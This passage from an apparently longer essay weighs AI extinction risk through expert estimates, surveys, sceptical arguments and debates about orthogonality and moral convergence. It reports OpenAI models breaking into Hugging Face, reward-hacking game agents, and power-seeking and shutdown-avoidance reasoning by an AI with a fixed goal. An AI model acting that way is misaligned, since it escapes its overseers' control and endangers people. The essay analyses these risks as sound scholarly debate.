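The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so.

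Carlsmith accepts the last point outright. He calls his figure a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, and says he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios outside the six premises. To address the concern about the number of premises, he rewrote the argument with only three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as a series of ways for things to go well, in case the gloomy phrasing was affecting his estimates. He adds that short arguments have the opposite fault, because a single premise can contain several unstated conditions, and that some events do depend on many things happening.

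The rewriting is weak evidence, as Carlsmith more or less admits, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions and was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. A better test would give the long version to one group and the short version to another. So the objection is a fair reason to suspect that 5% was too low, but we can't tell from it by how much.

Carlsmith also had reasons to think the risk might be lower. The argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong. The people he discussed it with most were his friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about AI.

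### The numbers people gave in 2026

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, and his estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans made the news after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that the figure was his own, not the company's, and that he called the risk from existing models low.

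Journalists soon changed the claim when they repeated it. The summary above the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the time frame as "this decade", several years shorter than Hubinger's, although the article itself reports it correctly. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), attributes the figure to Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" but had given no percentage.

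On 9 September the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire put the figure to Hinton. Her question was about AI killing all humans within a decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to say 1%, but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. In the same interview, Hinton said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less.

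A month later Hinton gave the *Guardian* a slightly different figure, a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number rests on neither science nor research, and that it doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, Hinton replied that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and wasn't making a prediction. He compared the risk to that of a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into.

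Huang is right that the number isn't based on a calculation. But Hinton still has to treat it partly as a prediction. People get into cars every day at a much smaller risk of death, so his comparison supports his warning only if the true risk is somewhere near the figure he gave.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave a higher figure in October at a conference held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reports that he saw a roughly one in three chance that advanced AI causes human extinction "or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation", and that he based this on intuition from his experience in the field, not on a model. But NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* gives one in three as the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years. If the first report is right, his figure for extinction alone must be lower than one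 in three, unless he thinks such a derailment would always end in extinction. Turner also said that the outcome depends on what people do next, and he was optimistic that science can solve the problem of making AI trustworthy.

In September, Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term," but he didn't put a number on it (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Loss of control is a broader outcome than extinction, and arguably more useful to ask about.

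Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, published interviews that autumn with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts, that members of safety teams are over-represented, and that the people who agreed to talk were mainly those with something to say. Palisade admits all this. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed insiders are frightened, but they don't show how many are.

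### What such a number can mean

Hubinger's 10% measures his own confidence, much like the odds at which he would accept a bet. A doctor who gives a patient a 10% risk of complications can usually base it on records of earlier patients, but there are no earlier superintelligences to count. Two people with the same information can reasonably differ.

These forecasts are also very hard to prove wrong. Someone who puts the risk of disaster by 2036 at 10% thinks survival is the most likely outcome, so survival would not refute them. Forecasters can show skill over hundreds of questions, but not on a single one, and if this disaster happened, nobody would be left to check the forecast. Still, a number is more specific than "significant risk". Carlsmith gave numbers for that reason, to make disagreement productive, and asked readers to treat them as very tentative.

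Carlsmith's revised figure and Hubinger's are both "more than 10%", but they are estimates of different risks. Carlsmith was estimating the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which people might survive, while Hubinger was estimating the risk of everyone dying within ten years. The difference in time frame matters a lot. A 10% risk per decade would add up to about 37% by 2070 if the rate stayed constant, though it probably wouldn't.

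### What surveys of researchers found

Individual statements come from people who chose to speak. To find out what the rest of the field thinks, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues. In October 2023, 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of 15%.

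One randomly chosen group of the survey's respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group answered the same question limited to the next 100 years, and a third estimated how likely human inability to control AI is to cause such an outcome. The median was 5% for the first two groups and 10% for the third. The third figure should be no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Overall, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but about half of that 68% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

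AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. The group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

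The median's doubling from 5% to 10% is less dramatic than it sounds, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can make that jump when only a few of them change their minds. The 51% who answered 10% or more were barely enough to put the median there. The answers also predate all the incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

Nine in ten people did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which deals mainly with the 2023 survey, gives fairly good evidence against this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. More tellingly, researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Some bias surely remains. Women, for example, replied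 at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that the extinction question is framed in a slanted way, and that speculation about the far future draws attention from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms AI already causes. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before anything about extinction. But it concedes that the answers can't separate extinction from disempowerment, because one question covered both, and that there are signs that many respondents had something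 short of extinction in mind. The 10% therefore can't be read as the chance that AI kills everyone, let alone that it does so because it has no use for them.

The way a question is framed can greatly change the answers. In the 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2042. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, it was 2098. In a 2023 experiment, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people answered in ordinary percentages. AI Impacts points out that this is a single result, and that somebody who means 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Even so, the result makes it hard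 to put much faith in the exact figures.

The surveys do show that concern isn't confined to a few campaigners. In the 2024 survey, about 760 published researchers put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. Asking researchers what they want instead of what they expect avoids some of the problems with probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

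### Why experts and good forecasters disagree

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at predicting the future, and the people with the best forecasting records tend to be much calmer about AI than the experts are. The Forecasting Research Institute collects specific predictions from AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments), then scores them as events unfold. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, treats these surveys as the best attempt so far to say whether AI will kill everyone. It concludes that nobody knows, and that AI probably won't, although the chance that it will is worryingly high.

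In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute examined why the two sides disagree. It brought together 11 worried experts on AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups read each other's arguments and discussed them for weeks, but their estimates hardly changed.

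The institute also had them look for questions with answers due by 2030 that ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the twenty-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. So a few more years of evidence, at least of the kind they could anticipate, may settle much less than either side would hope.

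The two groups' forecasts were far closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics also thought AI could do serious harm, but they mostly expected it to take much longer or to stop short of catastrophe.

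## The case that no such intelligence is on its way

Some writers and researchers reject the scenario behind all these estimates, in which a machine surpasses human intelligence and keeps improving. Their reasons differ, and hardly any of them claim that machines could never match people.

### A ladder of intelligence

In an essay calling superhuman AI a myth, the technology writer Kelly (2017) argues that people are wrong to picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with mice below geniuses and machines potentially above both. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly expects hundreds of new kinds of machine mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others. He thinks a general-purpose mind would be like a Swiss army knife, passable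 at many jobs but worse at each than a specialised tool.

Kelly is right that for most pairs of minds, each is better at some things, so there is no plain answer to which is smarter. But a mind that was better at everything would be smarter however the abilities were weighted, and the fact that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't rule out such a mind. On Carlsmith's argument, a machine could also be dangerous without being better at everything. The Swiss army knife analogy has a similar problem, because it compares a general machine with specialised machines instead of with people. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, finds his case unconvincing and calls it "almost certain" that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours.

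Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a limit, as temperature and speed do, and asks why humans couldn't already be at it. They could be, but he gives no reason to think so. A limit can be far above human ability, as the speed of light is far above the speed at which people can run.

Kelly's forecasts have held up less well than his main point. He predicted that none of the new minds would be general-purpose. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney agree with him that there is no ladder, but they write that an AI model will outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract, writing code or explaining a diagnosis with empathy. Kelly also found "zero evidence" that AI's abilities were growing exponentially on any measure. Ray Kurzweil, a famous believer in the singularity, had told him that AI advances one level at a time while each level takes exponentially more effort.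 There is now at least one measure that shows exponential growth. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But a task twice as long doesn't take twice the intelligence, so Kelly can still deny that there is any single quantity to measure.

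He never claimed to be certain. He puts the chance of a runaway superintelligence above zero, compares it to an asteroid strike, and supports work on making AI friendly.

### Why being clever might not be enough

François Chollet, who created the AI toolkit Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence is always specialised for a particular way of life, such as that of an octopus or a human. He appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

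Yudkowsky replied that the real world doesn't present all possible problems equally often, because it has patterns. Imagine predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. Someone who treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely will still say 50% after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession does better. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it sets the chance of heads on the next flip at

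$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

The rule starts by giving heads a 50% chance and raises it to 5/6 after four heads and no tails. It works for a coin with any bias, but it can't detect a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, which a person would notice. So some ways of learning are more general than others in a world like ours, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the human way is the most general possible.

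Chollet had a better argument from history. He argued that exceptionally clever people don't take over the world, and that a clever person raised in the jungle wouldn't achieve much. Civilisation solves hard problems, through billions of brains using books, computers and mathematics. He concluded that since no single human could build a superhuman AI, no single AI will be able to build one greater than itself.

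Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all roughly the same size and built to the same plan, so we can learn little from the differences between them about a brain a hundred times larger or a million times faster. He also pointed to Go. People had refined their play over a long history of recorded games, but in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself.

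But Go suits his reply unusually well, because a program can play any number of games inside a computer, while most science can't be done that way. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking, because the experiments take months or years and a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

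A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose thinking becomes $k$ times faster, but a fraction $s$ of the work, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/k}.$$

If $k$ is 1,000 and half the work is waiting, the project goes only about twice as fast. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't run new experiments in physics or biology, and suggested that AI might progress 50 times faster. By this formula, that is possible only if waiting makes up no more than about 2% of their work. A share that small is very hard to believe for medicine. It is conceivable for AI research, most of which happens on computers, although large experiments on computers also take time.

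The two also disagreed about the past, partly because Chollet was counting discoveries and Yudkowsky was counting economic output. Chollet claimed that science advances at a steady pace, with no more progress in physics from 1950 to 2000 than in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science has not sped up recently, and blamed bureaucracy, but noted that the world economy has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, liked parts of Chollet's essay but disagreed with him about the pace of science, which he thinks accelerates as scientists use each advance to make the next.

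Chollet described the AIs of 2017 as specialised in "extremely narrow tasks", which is no longer true of the leading systems. His forecast that a whole civilisation would improve AI, rather than one machine redesigning itself, has held up better. Riemer and Peter observed in July 2026 that models now help produce training data and write code for their successors, but that people still start every round of training or engineering.

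### Faster, but not different in kind

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks people could one day build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine that can do every type of thinking humans can. But he denies that any machine could understand things that people never could.

David Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *David Deutsch*, that a brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that its speed and memory allow. If someone builds a machine with more of either, he argued, people can use the same technology to extend their own thinking. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some ideas may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that any special hardware needed to understand them would just be another computer, which people could build and connect to their brains.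 He also argues that people are "universal explainers", so a person could learn any explanation that a machine could find.

Patel objected that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't total a bank deposit slip, and that it is hard to believe all of them could learn quantum computing. Deutsch thinks they could, unless they have brain damage. He compares them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, who still get very similar scores on intelligence tests. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly treat children differently because of some trait that identical twins share, perhaps in their appearance. He had no evidence for this, and offered it only to show that the correlation could have other explanations.

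Kelly agrees with Deutsch that a machine wouldn't stand above humanity, but he rejects Deutsch's premise. He points out that all universal computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* raises the same objection about people, arguing that if an explanation is too long for anybody to hold in mind, a difference in quantity has become a difference in kind. Deutsch would add memory to the brain, but nobody knows how to do that on the scale he needs, and a machine could have the extra memory long before people did.

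If Deutsch is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence is impossible, and so is the wholly new kind of intelligence in the popular claim. A speed superintelligence would still be possible, and it wouldn't necessarily be safe, because Deutsch thinks an AGI would have the same capacity for good and evil as a person.

Deutsch expects AGI to come in a sudden jump, not from chatbots that get gradually better at imitating people. He also told Patel that no AI short of an AGI could have had the idea for the smartphone. Such claims are hard to test if anyone can call a successful machine an AGI after the fact, but Deutsch has accepted one test in advance. He met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why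 it had picked that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch said such a model would convince him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

No model has done this yet. One of Deutsch's followers, in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, makes the stronger claim that language models only remix their training text. That is hard to reconcile with the 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI published in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), unless "remix" also describes much of what mathematicians do. But new proofs alone wouldn't satisfy Deutsch, who thinks that human thinking consists mainly of choosing what to pursue.

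### From ability to power

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world much as electricity and the internet did, and that treating it as "akin to a separate species" is a mistake. Their argument doesn't depend on settling what intelligence is. A "normal" technology, in their sense, can still be as important as electricity. They offer the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

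Their main reason is that an invention takes a long time to change how people live. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes a new method, such as the language model, from a product built on it, such as a code editor. People then have to adopt the product and adapt to it. A high test score shows that the method works, but not that anyone will find the product useful.

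According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, people who worry about superintelligence assume that a more capable system will be more powerful, so they concentrate on keeping control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that capability brings power automatically. In their view, a system gets power when people give it access, money and authority, which people can withhold. They therefore look for safety mainly in institutions, incentives and regulation.

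Radiology is their best example so far. In 2016 Hinton declared that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Prospect reports that it employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. He has since withdrawn the forecast. This is one hospital and one specialty, and cheaper scans may have created more work for radiologists. Still, it shows how badly forecasts can go wrong when people infer what will happen directly from what AI can do.

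Critics don't dispute that adoption has been slow, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects at the beginning don't prove that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* adds that profits and the rivalry between the United States and China will push companies past the usual obstacles. Narayanan himself has described a not-too-distant future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI, and *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* asks what is normal about that. If he is right, institutions could willingly give AI a great deal of power, at their own pace, and find it hard to take back.

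An AI could also gain power without being adopted. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody at Hugging Face had given them access. The slow adoption of AI by hospitals and companies doesn't show how quickly an AI can break into a computer. The incident isn't a clean counterexample, because the models were running on OpenAI's machines and got out through a flaw in its security, and Riemer and Peter blame the company's governance. Narayanan and Kapoor could also blame governance, since better institutions might have prevented the break-in, but their argument would then depend on institutions being competent as well as slow.

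Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not say by what date AI would have to prove abnormal for their main prediction to fail, so late 2026 is too early to judge it. They compare their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that makes 2027 the turning point and was published in April 2025, the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why they think a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. They are expanding their view into a book due in 2027, and by then one of the two views should look considerably less plausible.

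### Whether language models are the wrong path

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses their fears. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He thinks a machine would need to learn how the physical world works, and that it can't do so from text alone. Riemer and Peter point out that humans learn continuously from what they do, whereas a model's weights stay fixed while it is in use.

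A common argument on this side concerns errors. A language model produces its answer one fragment at a time, and El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, say that its risk of straying from the truth therefore grows exponentially with the length of the answer. If each step has a chance $e$ of going wrong, the chance that all $n$ steps are right is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

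At $e = 1\%$, a model would complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time, which would rule out any long plan.

The formula assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. A model that writes a program can run it, see that it fails and try again. If it catches and repairs 95% of its errors, the same calculation gives it a 78% chance of finishing 500 steps correctly. Its chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether it can check its work. It usually can with computer code, but it may not be able to with a historical claim or a long-range business plan.

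Chollet's more recent criticism is easier to test. In his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he said that pretraining on enormous datasets had "plateaued on true generalization", the ability to handle problems unlike any in the training data. In March 2026 he launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. People can work out the rules as they play, but Chollet told Fast Company Middle East (*A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*) that models can't, because they rely on memorisation and retrieval and are "lost" in a game they have never seen.

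The best model scored below 1% at the test's launch, but in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version, as the ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anyone who took Chollet's remark as a lasting limit on such models was wrong within six months. But he had already said at the launch that even a near-perfect score wouldn't amount to human-level intelligence, because each game takes only a few minutes of learning and a person learns for decades. His claim about pretraining could also still be right if the improvement came from a later stage of training. He expects AI to advance through systems that adapt to new problems, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

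Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was an AGI. Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks alone generalise poorly beyond their training data. He may well be right about Astra, but a system can fall short of general intelligence and still make his view of neural networks' limits look too pessimistic.

If LeCun and Marcus are right about language models, superintelligence will take longer, but it may still come. Companies already combine these models with reinforcement learning and other software, and they could switch to LeCun's approach if it worked better. LeCun's own estimate for human-level AI has dropped from several decades to within ten years, according to a table by El Louadi and Ben Romdhane. Some of the people he disagrees with expect it no sooner than he does.

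### Who gains from the idea

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025), who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses more on who profits from talk of superintelligence than on whether it is possible. He observes that some of the loudest warnings come from people building the technology, such as Altman and Elon Musk. He argues that the warnings present them as humanity's "reluctant guardians", who need enormous investment and little regulation to protect everyone from what they are making. Meanwhile, he writes, governments set up bodies to study hypothetical disasters and neglect warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm tracks. Riemer and Peter make a similar point about the claim that an AI agent "went rogue" at Hugging Face, which they say makes the technology sound impressive and excuses the company that failed to contain it.

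This is a good reason to discount what a chief executive says about his own product, but not to dismiss the danger, because people can profit from a true claim as easily as from a false one. The idea is also decades older than the companies, and Coxon left one of them to warn about it. Huang, who dismisses Hinton's estimate, has a financial interest too, since he runs a company that sells the chips AI needs. O'Sullivan's complaint about neglected workers holds up whether or not superintelligence is coming, and governments could deal with both problems.

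The companies' forecasting record gives him some support. In 2025 Musk said that chatbots would be smarter than humans that year, Altman thought that fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all software code by the end of the year. None of this had happened by mid-January 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026). Amodei may have been wrong mainly about the date and how far his company's experience would apply elsewhere. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

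## The case that a wiser machine would not turn on humans

Some people accept that a superintelligence may come but don't expect it to turn on humanity. Their reasons come from fields as different as moral philosophy and contract law, and only some depend on the machine being wise.

### Would it find out what is right?

The argument from moral convergence holds that good enough reasoners end up with the same moral views wherever they start. If it is a fact that killing everyone on Earth would be wrong, much as it is a fact that seven is a prime number, then a mind far better than ours at finding facts should discover it, and we might hope it would act accordingly.

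The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, identifies three conditions the argument depends on. There must be objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and learning them must compel the agent to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out.

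None of these is a fringe opinion. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

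The orthogonality thesis allows a machine to know every moral truth and not care. Dung argues that internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation, doesn't rule this out. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and never feel any pull to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say the professor isn't making a sincere moral judgement in calling killing wrong, because the motivation that belongs to one is missing. Likewise, they would say that a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips never really made the judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung writes. Many internalists also hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only agents who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can override that motivation.

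Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, makes a more modest claim. He suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to the rest of the world depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, it would be hard to remove moral responsiveness from a capable system. Dung replies that understanding morality isn't the same as caring about it, and that today's training methods seem to keep goals and ability separate. Reinforcement learning can make a system better at earning almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points instead of playing the game as intended.

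Dung admits that nobody knows whether every reward could produce the broad competence of a superintelligence. This is a large gap, because Railton's claim is about which minds are likely, not which are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes defenders of the thesis for blurring this distinction. It interprets Armstrong as meaning that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but argues that his wording suggests all pairings are about equally likely.

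Armstrong himself suggested to Häggström that the truth might lie between the orthogonality thesis and moral convergence. Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine that revises its goals over time could end up with almost any goals. If moral convergence is true, all such machines would end up with the same ones. But there might be a handful of possible outcomes, some good for people and some terrible, and the makers' job would be to give the machine starting goals that lead to a good one.

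### Clever enough to win but unable to reflect

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) think that the standard argument that AI is an existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. When its defenders say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. But when they say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which includes everything people can do and more.

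People can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, and a machine with general intelligence should be able to do the same. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never question its goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it could threaten humanity. A chess program plays superbly but has no information about the world beyond the board, so it is hard to see how it could act there. They accept that such systems could do very significant damage if people designed or used them badly.

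Häggström quotes Müller and Cannon's list of thoughts that a superintelligent Go player might have. It might realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. It might also realise that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, and that it is better to keep a promise than to break it. Müller and Cannon ask why pessimists expect the machine to think of robbery and murder but not of keeping promises.

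Häggström replies that the machine could think about promises as well as anyone. But to decide that one goal is better than another, it needs a standard of "better", and its only standard is its present goal. A paperclip machine that considers protecting ecosystems instead will judge each choice by how many paperclips it leads to, and will nearly always keep its goal. On this view the machine needs only one kind of intelligence, because even its thinking about goals serves the goal it already has.

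He describes an exception in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip machine and offers it a deal. If the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, the captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The paperclip machine agrees to rewrite its goal, since that is now the best way to get paperclips.

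The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that other things matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine which gave up paperclips for that reason would never have had them as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He concedes that this is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal.

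I find that concession more important than Häggström does.

Nobody has shown that training gives an AI one clear final goal. Häggström suggests that people change their aims so easily because they are confused about what they want, and a system that learned from human writing may be just as confused. Its goals might then shift as it reflected, as Müller and Cannon expect, though not necessarily towards kindness. Their dilemma doesn't refute the argument for doom, but it shows how much that argument relies on fixed goals.

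### No urge to dominate

Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker think that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. Humans inherited a drive for power from social primates that competed for rank. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that this drive is separate from intelligence, and that a machine that didn't evolve this way has no reason to have it. Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that it doesn't determine what the end is.

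Pinker and Bostrom agree that intelligence gives a machine no particular goal, a premise close to the orthogonality thesis, but they disagree about what happens once it has one. Müller and Cannon's Go player, like Omohundro's chess robot, has no goal of ruling, but it can't win while it is switched off. So LeCun and Pinker give a good reason not to expect ambition or cruelty for its own sake, but a machine could still seek power as a means to its goal.

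An AI could also acquire human drives from its training data rather than through evolution. Language models learn from an enormous record of people scheming, boasting and competing, and Microsoft's "Sydney" persona produced jealous replies.

The argument was still going in October 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander published an open letter challenging Pinker to debate the subject, according to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026).

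At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would protect people, though he admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically. His example was a baby and its mother, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

Instilling maternal care is the main difficulty, because a developer who could do it reliably could presumably instil other good goals too, and the problem of misalignment would be largely solved. Maternal care could also leave people disempowered. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and overrules it for its own good. People in the care of such a machine might be safe and happy but have no say in their future.

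### Peace by contract

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein propose that capable AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already do. They argue that this would give humans and AIs a reason not to fight, even if the AIs did not have good values.

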